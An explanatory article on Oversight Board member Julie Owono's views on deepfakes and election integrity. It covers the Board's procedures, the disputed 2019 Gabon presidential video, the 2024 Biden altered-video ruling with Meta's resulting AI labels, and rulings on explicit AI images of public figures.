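# Julie Owono on generative AI, deepfakes and election integrity on platforms

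## Who Julie Owono is and how the Oversight Board works

Julie Owono is a French and Cameroonian lawyer who works on freedom of expression online. She directs Internet Without Borders (Internet Sans Frontières), a digital rights group based in Paris. Since 2020 she has also been a member of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta funds the Board through a trust. Owono has commented publicly on manipulated media in politics since 2019, when she discussed a disputed video of Gabon's president. Generative AI, software that produces realistic video, sound and images on request, was not yet in common use.

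Owono holds a master's degree in international law from the Sorbonne and practised at the Paris Bar, according to the Oversight Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members*. She founded the Content Policy & Society Lab at Stanford University, partly, she said in 2022, to make students who hoped to be innovators think about safety before they built anything. At the time she was the lab's executive director. She is an affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and her current profile there lists her as the lab's founder. She is also a research fellow at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, and sits on the boards of several non-profits, including the Committee to Protect Journalists and WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights.

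In the Oversight Board's *Board Member Spotlight*, Owono gave two reasons for joining. The first was her years at Internet Without Borders documenting what happens when platforms fail their users, especially in countries that Silicon Valley tends to overlook. The consequences included hate speech that ended in violence, journalists being silenced, and activists being thrown off a platform with no recourse. The second was that she regards the governing of online speech as a constitutional question and wanted to work on it from the inside.

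### From a post to a ruling

Under the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025), a person who posted or reported a piece of content can appeal to the Board within 15 days of exhausting Meta's own appeals process. Meta can also refer cases that it considers significant and difficult. The Board cannot review private messages on WhatsApp and Messenger, or posts that break a country's law if a ruling to allow them could expose Meta to criminal liability or government action. The legal exclusion matters for political speech because a government may be able to prevent the Board from reviewing a post by outlawing it.

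A committee of members then chooses cases by majority vote and rejects almost all appeals. It looks for cases that expose a recurring problem, so that one ruling can guide many others. Owono recalled that by October 2021 the Board had received about 1.5 million appeals and published 23 decisions (Technology Policy Institute, *Julie Owono on the Importance of Establishing a Democratic Agenda*, 2022; recorded on 22 June 2022, though some listings date the interview 2025). She added that many appeals amount to complaints about Meta's chief executive. Quartz (2026) reported that the Board had issued more than 200 rulings in roughly five years.

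A panel of five members hears each standard case. The Board's staff assign them at random from those available, and at least one must come from the region that the post mainly affects. The panel can consult outside experts and question Meta, which may decline to answer on grounds such as privacy or legal privilege. The panel deliberates in private, and no member may abstain. If the five cannot agree, a majority decides. The whole Board then reads the draft decision, and a majority of its members can send the case to a new panel.

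The committee has up to 90 days to select a case, and the panel aims to decide within 90 days after the Board announces the selection. A ruling on a fake that spreads in the last week of a campaign will usually arrive after the vote. For urgent cases, an expedited procedure cuts the review to 30 days at most. The Board can also issue a shorter summary decision when Meta admits its mistake after the Board takes an interest in a case. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists standard, expedited and summary decisions as binding.

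The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta. The company must restore the post, remove it or add a warning screen within seven days, unless doing so would break the law. It must also look for identical posts in a parallel context and treat them the same way if it judges that it has the technical and operational capacity. The Board's recommendations about Meta's policies are not binding, nor are its policy advisory opinions, which Meta can request on general questions. Meta must reply publicly to each of these within 60 days, but it can refuse to adopt them. According to Meta's own *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by December 2025, a count that may include recommendations it refused.

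### Whose view a decision expresses

The Board publishes the names of its members but not the names of the five who decide a case. The charter of the Oversight Board (2023) allows panels to remain anonymous, and under the bylaws the Board does not release panelists' names with a decision, to protect their safety. The charter also allows a panel to include the reasons its members disagreed, and the bylaws require the written decision to include any concurring or dissenting view when the panel cannot reach consensus. Readers can therefore learn why a minority objected without learning who was in it. Members also agree to keep deliberations confidential and to comment on decisions only through joint statements.

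A Board decision therefore does not show how Owono voted, or even that she sat on the panel. Evidence of her views has to come from what she has said or written under her own name. A statement by Internet Without Borders is the organisation's position, and counts as hers only if she signs it or is quoted in it. Owono makes a similar distinction herself. In the 2022 interview she said her remarks on platforms' business models were personal, and she did the same in 2023 when she extended a point about social media to the whole technology industry.

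### Four terms

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In its 2026 ruling *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board considered a deepfake of a British local politician. The Board told Meta to remove the video because it contained hate speech against refugees, which would also have been grounds for removing a genuine video.

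A cheap fake is real footage that someone has cut, looped or slowed until it misleads, which requires no AI. One example is a speech slowed so that the speaker sounds drunk. Another is the altered video of President Joe Biden on which the Board ruled in 2024. Meta and the Board use "manipulated media" for altered content in general, so the term covers both the slowed speech and an AI-generated politician.

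The liar's dividend is the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake once the public knows that fakes are common. For example, a minister caught on hidden camera taking a bribe benefits if he calls the recording a deepfake and enough voters believe him.

### The three-part test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, protects freedom of expression. It lets states limit that freedom only if the limit rests on a clear rule, serves a legitimate aim such as protecting the rights of others, and is necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. Lawyers call this the three-part test. The treaty binds states, not companies, but the test applies to Meta because it has committed itself to the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which businesses should avoid harming human rights. In Meta's case, the company's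 published rules take the place of the law. Under its charter, the Board formally judges Meta's decisions against the company's own policies and values, and pays particular attention to human rights norms when Meta has removed a post.

Owono has stated the test in slightly different ways. In 2022 she told the Technology Policy Institute that limits imposed by companies should be necessary, proportionate, and based on a clear law that respects human rights. She did not list a legitimate aim as a requirement, but her examples address it. She said India adopted rules against fake news, which she called a noble aim, and the authorities used them to make platforms take down criticism of the government's response to the pandemic. On her account, a limit with a good purpose must still meet the test's other requirements.

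Owono explained the test more fully a year later in *Meta Oversight Board with Julie Owono* (2023), from the political communication podcast Wonks and War Rooms. She traced the test to the Covenant, named the legitimate aim, and turned the parts into questions about a particular post: whether the user could have known what the rules allowed, whether taking the post down was proportionate, and whether the platform could have reached the same goal another way. The last two overlap in her wording, since both depend on whether a milder measure than removal would have been enough. For manipulated media, that measure is usually a label.

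An invented case shows how the test works. Ten days before an election, a comedian posts an AI-made video of the finance minister feeding banknotes to a goat and singing the national anthem. A rule against "misleading content" would be too vague to tell the comedian whether her video is allowed. A published rule against altered video that is likely to deceive, with an exception for satire, would be clear enough. The platform can legitimately aim to protect voters from deception, but not to spare the minister ridicule. Since the video would deceive hardly anyone, the platform has no need to act and should leave it up.

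If another account trims the video to four seconds of the minister holding banknotes and posts them as news footage of a theft, some viewers may believe it. A label saying that AI produced the clip would correct them and leave the post up for debate, so removal would go further than the aim requires. If someone instead uses a clone of the minister's voice to announce that voting has moved to the following day, a viewer who misses the label may miss the chance to vote, and the case for removal is much stronger. The choice between labelling and removing often depends on how many people read and believe labels, a factual question that the test does not answer.

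### Checks and balances, and who pays for them

Owono supports outside oversight because she distrusts concentrated power. She told Wonks and War Rooms that anyone who alone decides what is wise will abuse that power, however good their intentions. Until recently, a few Silicon Valley executives, along with unseen moderators, decided what billions of people could post. She wants separate institutions and public procedures to limit them, as they limit governments in a democracy.

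She does not want governments to take over the job alone. In 2022 she said that laws on online content can turn companies into "agents of censorship", and she cited Turkey's demand that platforms keep a local representative, who may run a personal risk by refusing an order. She prefers talks among several parties. When Cameroon cut off the internet and then social media, citing fake news and hate speech, Internet Without Borders brought together officials, platforms, telecoms companies, diplomats and local groups. Owono credits those talks with persuading the government not to block access again, though other pressures may also have influenced the government.

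Owono values the Board because Meta must at least answer it in public. Her own organisation had made countless recommendations to platforms, often without result. She applied the same reasoning to the Board's best-known case, on Meta's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. The Board asked whether Facebook's algorithms had helped to spread the claim that the election was stolen, and Meta declined to answer. Owono counted the public refusal as a gain because it gave other organisations a reason to press the point. At the end of the 2023 interview she turned to generative AI. She said it had great uses but raised many questions about disinformation, and that platforms needed to settle their principles and procedures before the technology advanced further.

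Critics reply that the Board is too small and too dependent to provide such a check. The critic Jan Penfrat argued in Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* (2025) that effective oversight would have to be "a lot bigger and a lot faster" and have the power to change how Meta's platforms work. Events support his point about power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, ended the company's US fact-checking programme in January 2025. Three months later, the Board could only call the decision hasty and recommend that Meta study the replacement. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) recounted that Meta withdrew a request for guidance on its handling of posts about Russia's war in Ukraine in May 2022, and that the Board could only express disappointment. The Board's remit may be widening a little. In June 2026 it questioned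 the fairness of Meta's procedure for banning whole accounts, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026).

Meta put $130 million into the Oversight Board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The Board stresses that the company cannot take this money back. Trustees, whom Meta appoints, can remove a member for breaching the code of conduct but not for a decision about content. These rules protect Owono and her colleagues if they rule against Meta, but under the bylaws Meta still decides on future funding after reading the trust's reports. Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the company had cut its support significantly in 2026 and might end it after 2028. On 28 May 2026 the Board announced a further $13 million, according to Reuters, which secures its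 work through 2028. By comparison, Meta had pledged in 2024 to give at least $30 million a year for three years.

Owono has answered the charge that the Board is a public relations exercise. In her profile on the Oversight Board's own website, she wrote that the Board's rulings bind Meta, that Meta has complied with them, and that the company must respond publicly to recommendations, though she conceded that the mandate has limits. Her answer counters the view that Meta can ignore a ruling. It does not address Penfrat's point about scale and systems, since a company can obey 200 rulings and still design its products as it likes. She was writing there as a paid member, and the Board also sponsored the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Five Years Of The Oversight Board, From Experiment To Essential Institution*, in which she discussed the Board's cost and influence.

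## 2019 to 2023: the Gabon video and deepfakes in African politics

Owono's early public comments on deepfakes were about a video of Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, which his government released on 31 December 2018. Some viewers suspected it was fake, and a week later a group of soldiers tried to seize power. Owono used the case to argue that platforms should respond to a suspected deepfake even when nobody can prove it is fake, and she kept making that argument after specialists had found no sign of forgery.

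### A president out of sight

Bongo fell ill on 24 October 2018 at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. Two sources soon told Reuters that he had suffered a stroke, VOA reported, but a government spokesman denied it and cited severe fatigue. In November the presidency admitted that the illness was serious and that tests had found bleeding, according to The EastAfrican's *Gabon presidency admits leader Bongo seriously ill* (2018). The vice-president confirmed the stroke only in December.

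By then Bongo had moved to Morocco to convalesce, and the public had seen little of him beyond a photograph and some silent video, according to The EastAfrican's *VP says Gabonese president suffered a stroke*. People remembered the secrecy around the 2009 death of his father, President Omar Bongo, and rumours spread that the son was incapacitated or dead.

Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* explained in March 2019 that if Bongo proved unfit, the head of the Senate would take over and Gabon would hold an election within 60 days. Owono told the magazine that Bongo had been unable to name a successor, so an election would be open to candidates whom the ruling family had not chosen. Civil society groups therefore believed that the government had a motive to lie about whether Bongo was fit.

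Bongo recorded his New Year address in Rabat, seated at a table that hid his lower body. He admitted to "a difficult period" and said he was better. Africanews' *I am now fine Ali Bongo tells Gabonese in New Year message* (2019) described his delivery as seemingly effortless. A Reuters report in The Irish Times, *Gabon thwarts military coup attempt in president's absence*, said he slurred his speech and appeared unable to move his right arm.

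On 7 January 2019, soldiers led by Lieutenant Kelly Ondo Obiang of the Republican Guard stormed the state broadcaster and called for an uprising. The coup attempt collapsed within hours. Security forces killed two of the group and captured the others. In 2021 a military court sentenced Ondo Obiang and two other soldiers to 15 years in prison and acquitted six co-defendants, according to Daily Monitor's *Three soldiers behind Gabon's failed 2019 coup jailed for 15 years*. He was released on 30 August 2025 under an amnesty, according to International IDEA's *Government grants general amnesty to participants in 2019 and 2023 coups* (2025).

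Owono's accounts contain some errors. In The Ballot's *Don't Trust Your Eyes, Don't Trust Your Ears*, an undated interview from about 2020, she said the authorities arrested the plotters and then killed them. *Gabon*, a page on the affair by her organisation, Internet Without Borders, dates the stroke to August 2018 and the coup attempt to 6 January.

She also told The Ballot that the soldiers acted because they did not recognise the man on television as the president. But in their broadcast, Ondo Obiang said the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job, and the soldiers accused unnamed people of putting a sick man on show. Both complaints imply that the man in the video was Bongo. The soldiers also cited killings after the disputed election of 2016, and their lawyers later said they had wanted to stop the president's brother, then an intelligence chief, from taking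 power by force. The address clearly contributed to the coup attempt, but there is little evidence that belief in a deepfake did.

### What the specialists found

Bruno Ben Moubamba, a politician who had run against Bongo twice, called the video a deepfake. He told Mother Jones that the president's face seemed almost suspended above his jaw and that his eyes and jaw moved out of sync. Other critics noted that Bongo blinked about 13 times in two minutes, less than half the average rate. Early deepfakes often blinked too little because the software was trained on photographs, in which people's eyes are usually open.

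Mother Jones consulted Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist then at Dartmouth College, who compared the address with other videos of Bongo. He found that neither the speech patterns nor the appearance matched, and he thought something looked wrong. Deeptrace, a company that detected fake video, did not believe the address was a deepfake. Neither Farid nor Deeptrace would give a definite verdict. Marc Ona Essangui, a Gabonese activist, accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition but thought the man on screen was Bongo and that a stroke could explain the differences.

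Later findings favour Ona Essangui's explanation. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) reported that forensic analysis had since found no signs of manipulation. The report was written for Deeptrace, which had advised on the case, so it was not an independent check on the company's first opinion. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) reported the same forensic results. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* attributed Bongo's appearance to makeup, poor health and cosmetic surgery.

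The video was almost certainly genuine. Internet Without Borders pointed out that forensic tools can miss a fake, especially when compression has blurred the traces, but the content of the video also counts against forgery. A government using AI to hide the effects of a stroke would probably not have shown its president slurring his words and unable to move his arm. Bongo returned to Gabon in mid-January, according to DW's *Gabon* (2019), and later appeared in public.

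The doubts about Bongo's fitness to govern had a stronger basis. In November 2025 a Gabonese court convicted his wife and son of corruption. Prosecutors said the two had exploited his poor health to run the country for their own profit, according to International IDEA's *Former first lady, son and their associates convicted of corruption* (2025). The verdict deserves some caution because both denied the allegation and the court tried them in their absence, two years after soldiers had removed Bongo from power.

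### Suspicion as a reason to act

Owono brought the controversy to Mother Jones. Internet Without Borders also raised the doubts with Facebook, where the video had aired. The organization said it could not be certain the video was fake, but that the stakes were high enough for Facebook to know about the problem and decide what to do. Owono said in the Ballot interview that Facebook had never officially reacted. In 2019, the company told Mother Jones that it was extending its work on manipulated media to deepfakes, but its statement did not address the Gabon video.

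Owono argued that "the very fact that there was a suspicion" should have prompted some part of the company to act, even without proof, because the video had political effects whether or not it was genuine. In remarks to Politico, reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Welcome to the age of uncertainty*, she described a "total information disorder" in which people wondered whether an impersonator was running the country.

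She also pointed out that Gabonese who questioned the video put themselves at risk. Her organisation found that the government had censored almost all the online news sites that criticised the secrecy about Bongo's health. One of them, Gabon Review, had asked in January 2019 whether the address was a deepfake. Later that year the authorities withdrew the accreditation of Radio France Internationale's correspondent after he reported on the president's condition at a parade. They also threatened Bloomberg with legal action for revealing that Bongo was in hospital in Britain. When a government prevents the press from investigating, a foreign platform may be one of the few institutions that can.

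It is harder to say what Facebook should have done. Removing the Bongo video would have deprived citizens of footage of their president that was probably real, and Facebook had no rule to support removal. In May 2019 an altered video made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, seem drunk. Facebook left it up because no policy required it to remove false information, according to *The Emerging Threats of Deepfake Attacks and Countermeasures* (2020). Labelling the Bongo video's authenticity as disputed would have been milder, but it would have lent Facebook's authority to a rumour that was probably false, in a country where soldiers had just attempted a coup.

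Facebook could have taken the smaller steps of replying to Internet Without Borders, asking the presidency for the original recording, commissioning an independent examination and publishing the result. These steps would not have prevented the coup attempt, since Owono's account suggests that her organisation approached Facebook afterwards. A forensic report also could not have settled whether Bongo was fit to govern. His medical records might have, but Owono noted that the government never provided them.

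A rule that triggers action on suspicion alone would also be easy to abuse. In June 2019, a sex tape circulated that allegedly showed Malaysia's economic affairs minister with a rival minister's male aide. The aide said it was real. The minister and his supporters, including the prime minister, called it a deepfake, but Ajder and colleagues reported that international experts found no signs of manipulation. If suspicion were enough for a warning label, the minister's allies could have obtained one by denying that the tape was genuine. Sam Gregory of WITNESS told MIT Technology Review that activists in Brazil feared footage of police killing civilians would no longer be enough to start an investigation, because officials could say it was fake.

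Opposition movements can exploit doubt too. Adler (2019), reporting for the radio programme Radiolab, followed opponents of Bongo who used tweets, videos and the uncertainty around them to harass him from abroad. Viewers may also doubt a recording more because of their political loyalties than because of the recording itself. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed the 106 most-liked comments on a March 2024 post that carried a deepfake recording of General al-Burhan, Sudan's army chief, and accused him of orchestrating an attack on civilians. Commenters generally distrusted the post, mostly because its story clashed with their political views. This is evidence from one post, and the commenters happened to be right, but a platform that counted such complaints would learn little about whether a recording was fake.

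Owono makes a more convincing case for investigation than for labels or removal. A credible local group that raises doubts about who is governing a country deserves a prompt inquiry and a public answer. Her request to Facebook fits this narrower argument, but in the interview she did not say how strong a suspicion must be or who may raise it.

### A labelled fake from Cameroon

Owono did not think platforms should treat every deepfake as a threat. She told The Ballot that activists in Cameroon had published a deepfake of the French ambassador saying things like "Cameroon belongs to France". They said it was a deepfake when they shared it, and joked that France had finally recognised Cameroon as a colony. Internet Without Borders had been urging closer attention to how deepfakes affected the way the country was governed. Now it had to consider how far freedom of expression protected deepfakes,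 and Owono said the organisation was still debating this.

She based her own answer on the human rights rules behind the three-part test. International texts protect caricature, especially of public figures, and she wanted platforms to start from those texts rather than from internal company rules that the public could neither see nor influence. On this view, the ambassador video was satire that exposed a troubling colonial relationship.

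The Cameroonian case is easy because the activists told viewers what they were watching. But anyone could download the clip and repost it without the explanation, and a viewer who already distrusted France might believe it. WITNESS's *Deepfakes and Satire Report Released* warned that people increasingly claim they were "just joking" after a video has caused harm. The collaboration between WITNESS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that produced the report also saw a danger that automated moderation would remove real satire. It argued in Documentary magazine that satire depends on an audience that knows what is real, and that AI-generated video is eroding that knowledge. A platform that followed Owono's approach would have to judge each copy in context, and might protect the activists' post while labelling an unmarked copy of the same footage.

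Owono returned to the subject on 1 October 2020 in an online discussion in WITNESS's series *Deepfakery*. The other speakers were Evelyn Aswad, a law professor and fellow member of the Oversight Board, and Adebayo Okeowo, who managed WITNESS's Africa programme. Okeowo was more concerned about cheap fakes. Immerse quoted him as saying they were very prevalent in Africa, where footage shared out of context went viral and few people could identify it quickly.

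According to The Ballot's interviewer, Owono thought deepfakes were more common in African politics than in American politics. Her two examples do not show this, because the Bongo video was almost certainly genuine and the ambassador video was open satire. She also said that regimes used deepfakes to promote false accounts, a danger the Institute for Security Studies has since described in *Deepfakes are helping Africa's strongmen stay in power*. Ajder and colleagues counted 14,678 deepfake videos online in 2019, 96% of them pornographic, but they searched only the English-speaking internet and could easily have missed political fakes in French or in African languages.

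### Local expertise and early detection

Activists in Gabon suspected their government of publishing a deepfake but had no way to check. Owono wanted platforms and researchers at universities in the global North to work with them, train them and share detection tools. Her model was internet shutdown monitoring. When activists believe that a government has cut the network, they can check with tools that measure connections worldwide, and the data protect them from the charge of spreading false information.

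Video is harder to check than a shutdown, which produces a measurable loss of connections. Farid and Deeptrace leaned toward opposite conclusions after watching the same clip. In early 2019 a laboratory could have given Gabonese activists only a qualified opinion, though that might still have helped them, particularly alongside reporting on the ground. Britt Paris, a researcher in information studies, told MIT Technology Review that technical models cannot interpret a faked video across cultural contexts.

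Owono took up the idea in a 2020 fellowship at Stanford. According to Stanford University's *Julie Owono*, the project aimed to help African civil society groups get better at detecting disinformation and hate speech, and to combine that skill with their knowledge of local politics. The groups would work with platforms to build a system that spotted such content before it went viral. Stanford's description doesn't include any results. Early warning would have suited Gabon, where the coup attempt came only a week after the address. But it would also mean judging posts before most people had seen them, which could silence legitimate speech if a warning led straight to removal.

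Such a system would need money and staff from the platforms. Owono told Mother Jones that their efforts against misinformation in developing countries were feeble compared with their work in the West, and that delay would make matters worse. She said everyone was praising what AI could do for African governments while nobody mentioned the risks. She told The Ballot that a company cannot seek growth and profit in the global South without accepting political responsibility there. In 2021 she told the news site Rest of World that companies needed more moderators and had to explain to the authorities that everyone must follow the platforms' rules. The Berkman Klein Center republished the remark.

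Owono gave one of her early comments after the release of ChatGPT in *How the internet and ChatGPT will cause the rise or fall*, an April 2023 podcast interview with Tremble (2023). The show notes paraphrase her as saying that people will weaponise platforms and that companies must act before harm occurs. Their examples of misuse include deepfakes and "presidents who were sick giving a speech the next day", which looks like a reference to Bongo. If the paraphrase is accurate, she was still treating his address as a probable fake more than three years after the forensic findings. The notes also include the view that the people who create AI are a greater worry than the technology, but it is unclear whether this was Owono's view or her host's.

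### Rules against "fake news"

Owono feared that measures against deepfakes would silence the people she wanted to protect. When The Ballot's interviewer said that laws against "fake news" around the world had ended up targeting journalists and opposition members, she agreed that this was a trend. She hoped platforms would be open about how they handled deepfakes and objected to sorting all information into "fake news" and everything else.

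Gabon's government gave evidence for her concern. In October 2018, its spokesman attributed Bongo's illness to fatigue and urged the public to beware of fake news about the president's health, as BusinessGhana's *Gabon president recovering in hospital* (2018) reported. An official with the power to delete false reports that month could have deleted the true report of Bongo's stroke. The ban on a Cameroon-based television station, which Africanews' *Gabon president recovering in Saudi still in charge* (2018) described, is a harder case because the station had wrongly reported that Bongo was dead. But the government's secrecy had made the false report easier to believe, and a prompt medical bulletin would have corrected it without closing a news outlet.

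When Bongo stood for a third term in August 2023, the government cut off the internet on polling day, again supposedly to combat misinformation, according to a report on Connecticut Public (2023). The reporter said the official result had very little legitimacy. Soldiers, including members of Bongo's presidential guard, then overthrew him.

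## 2024: the Biden video, explicit AI images and automated moderation

In 2024 the Oversight Board issued two rulings and two papers on altered and AI-made content. In February it advised Meta to label misleading videos of politicians and leave them online. In July it told Meta to remove sexual deepfakes of two women, because a label does not stop people from sharing and viewing such images. Owono appears to have made no public comment on the rulings or the papers. Her earlier statements overlap with the Board's reasoning in places, but they do not show whether she agreed with it.

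### The altered Biden video

In October 2022 President Joe Biden voted in the US midterm elections with his adult granddaughter, a first-time voter. They exchanged "I Voted" stickers, according to the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). Biden placed one above her chest, as she instructed, and kissed her on the cheek. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip that repeated the moment his hand touched her, so that he seemed to be groping her. The user added a song with a sexual lyric and a caption calling Biden a "sick pedophile".

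Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report automatically, and after an appeal a human reviewer left the post up. It had only about 30 views, although other posts with the same clip had gone viral four months earlier.

Meta's manipulated media rule, which dated from 2020, did not cover the clip. It banned only video that was made or altered with AI and showed people saying words they had not said. The Biden clip was a cheap fake, edited without AI, and it misrepresented what he did rather than what he said. The rule also applied only if an average viewer would probably miss the alteration, and most Board members thought the loop was obvious. The Board therefore upheld Meta's decision to leave the post up.

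The Oversight Board nevertheless called the policy incoherent. Under the rule, Meta would remove an AI video of a candidate confessing to bribery but leave up fake audio of the same confession, or an AI video of the candidate pocketing the cash. Meta said that in 2020 it had considered videos with fake speech the most misleading kind and the easiest to detect reliably. The Board doubted that this was still true. In the Board's press release, co-chair Michael McConnell said the lack of any rule on fake audio was perhaps the most worrying gap.

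The policy also did badly on the three-part test. Meta published it in two places with different wording, and one version mistakenly banned video likely to make people believe that AI had produced it. Meta presumably meant video that hid its artificial origin. The Oversight Board held that Meta's stated aim of preventing people from being misled could not justify a restriction by itself, because political opponents routinely call each other's claims misleading. Protecting the right to vote could justify one, if Meta specified the harm it wanted to prevent.

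The Board recommended that Meta extend the policy to audio, to actions as well as words, and to content edited by any method. It wanted a single policy that defined the harms it was meant to prevent. It also asked Meta to stop removing manipulated media that broke no other rule, and instead to label it as significantly altered and potentially misleading.

The label was to go on every identical copy of the video. Fact-checkers had already rated other posts containing the Biden clip, but their ratings applied to the video and caption together, so Meta had not extended them to the post with a different caption. Meta was cautious because some captions discuss whether a video is authentic. A journalist debunking the clip would get the same label as the person spreading it, but that seems a small drawback compared with the benefit of reaching the other copies.

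### Meta's new policy

According to Meta's *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta accepted all three recommendations on 5 April 2024. From May, it would label video, audio and images "Made with AI" if it detected standard industry signals of AI use or the uploader disclosed it. From July, it would stop removing content solely for being manipulated, but would still remove posts that broke other rules, such as those against voter interference and bullying. If altered content created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, Meta might apply a more prominent label, later known as the High Risk label. Meta had surveyed more than 23,000 people in 13 countries, and 82% favoured warning labels on AI content that showed people saying things they had not said.

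In *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's statement that it was implementing the recommendations in full. Yet the ordinary label would not have applied to the Biden video that led to it. Nobody had used AI to loop the footage, so Meta would have found no AI signal and the user would have had no AI use to disclose. Only the more prominent label or a fact-checker's rating could have applied. Meta based its ordinary label on the distinction between AI-made and other content, which the Board had warned platforms could not reliably draw at scale.

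Meta's detection was incomplete even for AI content. Media Matters, a US watchdog group, noted in February 2024 that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had said the company could not yet detect AI-made video or audio. Meta would rely on users to disclose such content, but people trying to deceive voters have little reason to do so.

Facebook displayed its AI label, by then worded "AI info", more than 380 billion times over 29 days in October 2024, according to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*. Users clicked on it or took some other action more than 26 million times, or about once in 15,000 displays. People can read a label without clicking, so the low rate does not mean they ignored it. The figures also leave out misleading posts that were never labeled. After a manipulated recording circulated before Iraqi Kurdistan's election that same month, the Oversight Board had to ask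 Meta again to label every copy.

### Labels or removal

The Oversight Board argued for labels mainly on freedom of expression grounds, since removal restricts speech more than necessary if a label can prevent the harm. It added that removal can breed distrust and accusations of a cover-up. Platforms also make mistakes, and wrongly labeling a satirist's video does the satirist less harm than wrongly removing it. With a label about how a video was made, Meta also doesn't have to rule on whether the video's political message is true.

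The Board also argued that fact-checking was uneven across languages and markets, and that Meta could apply labels more widely without waiting for fact-checkers. This is less convincing, because someone still has to establish that the footage is misleading. With a looped clip, that usually means finding the original, and the Board did not explain who would do this in a country with few fact-checkers.

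Critics objected that a label leaves a harmful fake in circulation. The New Republic argued, according to a summary by the news aggregator Improve the News, that a false video of the president is dangerous even with a label and that the Board should have removed it. A minority of the Board also favoured removal. They thought the clip was defamatory, harmed the electoral process and showed something viewers might mistake for evidence of a serious crime, and that no milder measure would prevent the damage. Meta had also justified removal in its old policy by saying that experts believed further discussion often could not correct false beliefs about manipulated media. If so, labels would often fail too, but Meta gave the Board no evidence for the claim.

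The Board acknowledged that labels have some weaknesses. Meta had earlier given it evidence that labels become less effective over time, possibly because people see too many of them. If Meta labelled only a small share of fakes, users might also assume that everything else was genuine. Partly for these reasons, the Board left photographs out of its recommendation, though Meta decided to label images as well.

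Under the proposed wording, a viewer who reads that the clip is "significantly altered" may still believe that Biden groped his granddaughter and that someone merely trimmed the footage. A link to the original video would correct that belief much better.

The case for removing the Biden post was weak because its editing was visible and hardly anyone saw it. A convincing fake confession by a candidate, released the night before a vote, would be much harder to decide. Meta removes false information about how or when to vote, but that rule does not cover lies about candidates, so the confession would stay up with a label at most. The Board's preference for labels is sound when people have time to see a correction, but less so when they don't.

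Owono's reading of the three-part test and her defence of satire both fit the Board's preference for milder measures. Her request to Facebook over the Gabon video is harder to reconcile with the Board's approach, because it was based on suspicion, while the Board's label applies only once Meta has identified the content as altered.

### Elections in less profitable countries

At least 80 countries were due to hold elections in 2024. In May three Oversight Board members, McConnell, Pamela San Martin and Afia Asantewaa Asare-Kyei, published the Board's paper *Content Moderation in a Historic Election Year* (2024), which all the members reviewed. The three found that cheap fakes were more common than AI fakes and could be just as harmful. They wanted clear standards for both, based on the harm platforms were trying to prevent. They also blamed Meta's news feed and recommendation algorithms for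 helping disinformation spread.

Their most important point for Africa was that companies should not neglect elections in countries the companies considered less lucrative, where the effects on human rights could be most severe. They called for basic standards everywhere and enough staff who knew the local language and context, whether or not a company had business interests there. Owono had argued much the same in The Ballot.

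The members did not publish figures for Meta's spending in each country, so readers could not judge the size of the gap. Meta had promised to report on its election work worldwide later that year, using measures of success that the Board had requested.

The paper also warned, as Owono had, that governments use claims of disinformation to suppress criticism. At the Board's urging, Meta now tells users when it has removed a post at a government's request. Better rules on deepfakes would still leave other gaps. Brookings, a US research institute, reported fears that campaigns would spread false information through their own social media accounts. Meta's fact-checkers do not rate statements by politicians, so a candidate's lie can avoid the scrutiny that a doctored video receives.

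### Two explicit images

In July 2024 the Oversight Board decided two cases together in *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures*. One image showed a nude woman resembling an Indian public figure, seen from behind with her face visible. It appeared on an Instagram account that posted only AI-made images of Indian women. The other showed a nude woman resembling an American public figure being groped. A user had posted it in a Facebook group for AI creations and named the public figure in the caption.

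A user reported the Indian image as pornography. Nobody at Meta reviewed the report within 48 hours, so the system closed it. The system also closed the user's appeal. Meta removed the image only after the Board selected the case.

Meta's system removed the American image automatically because Meta's specialists had earlier removed an identical copy and added it to a Media Matching Service bank. The bank stores a digital fingerprint of each image, and the system checks new uploads against these fingerprints. The person who posted the later copy appealed, saying that it was meant to entertain, but the system automatically closed the appeal too.

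When the Board asked why Meta had banked only one of the images, the company replied that media reports had shown the American image was spreading, but it had found no such reports about the Indian one. Meta then banked the Indian image too. News coverage is a poor guide to harm because it favours people who are famous where journalists are paying attention and does almost nothing to help private individuals. Meta did have a reason for caution, since wrongly banking an image leads to many wrongful removals.

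Meta told the Board that automatic closing applied to every type of complaint except child sexual abuse material, if nobody reviewed the complaint within 48 hours and the software did not rate a violation as highly likely. The Board thought even a 48-hour wait could be harmful in cases of sexual abuse, but said it knew too little about automatic closing to recommend a change.

The Board required removal here because the harm comes from sharing and viewing the image, even if everyone knows it is fake. The American Sunlight Project told the Board that a sexual deepfake could ruin a female candidate's standing with voters and, in some countries, endanger her life.

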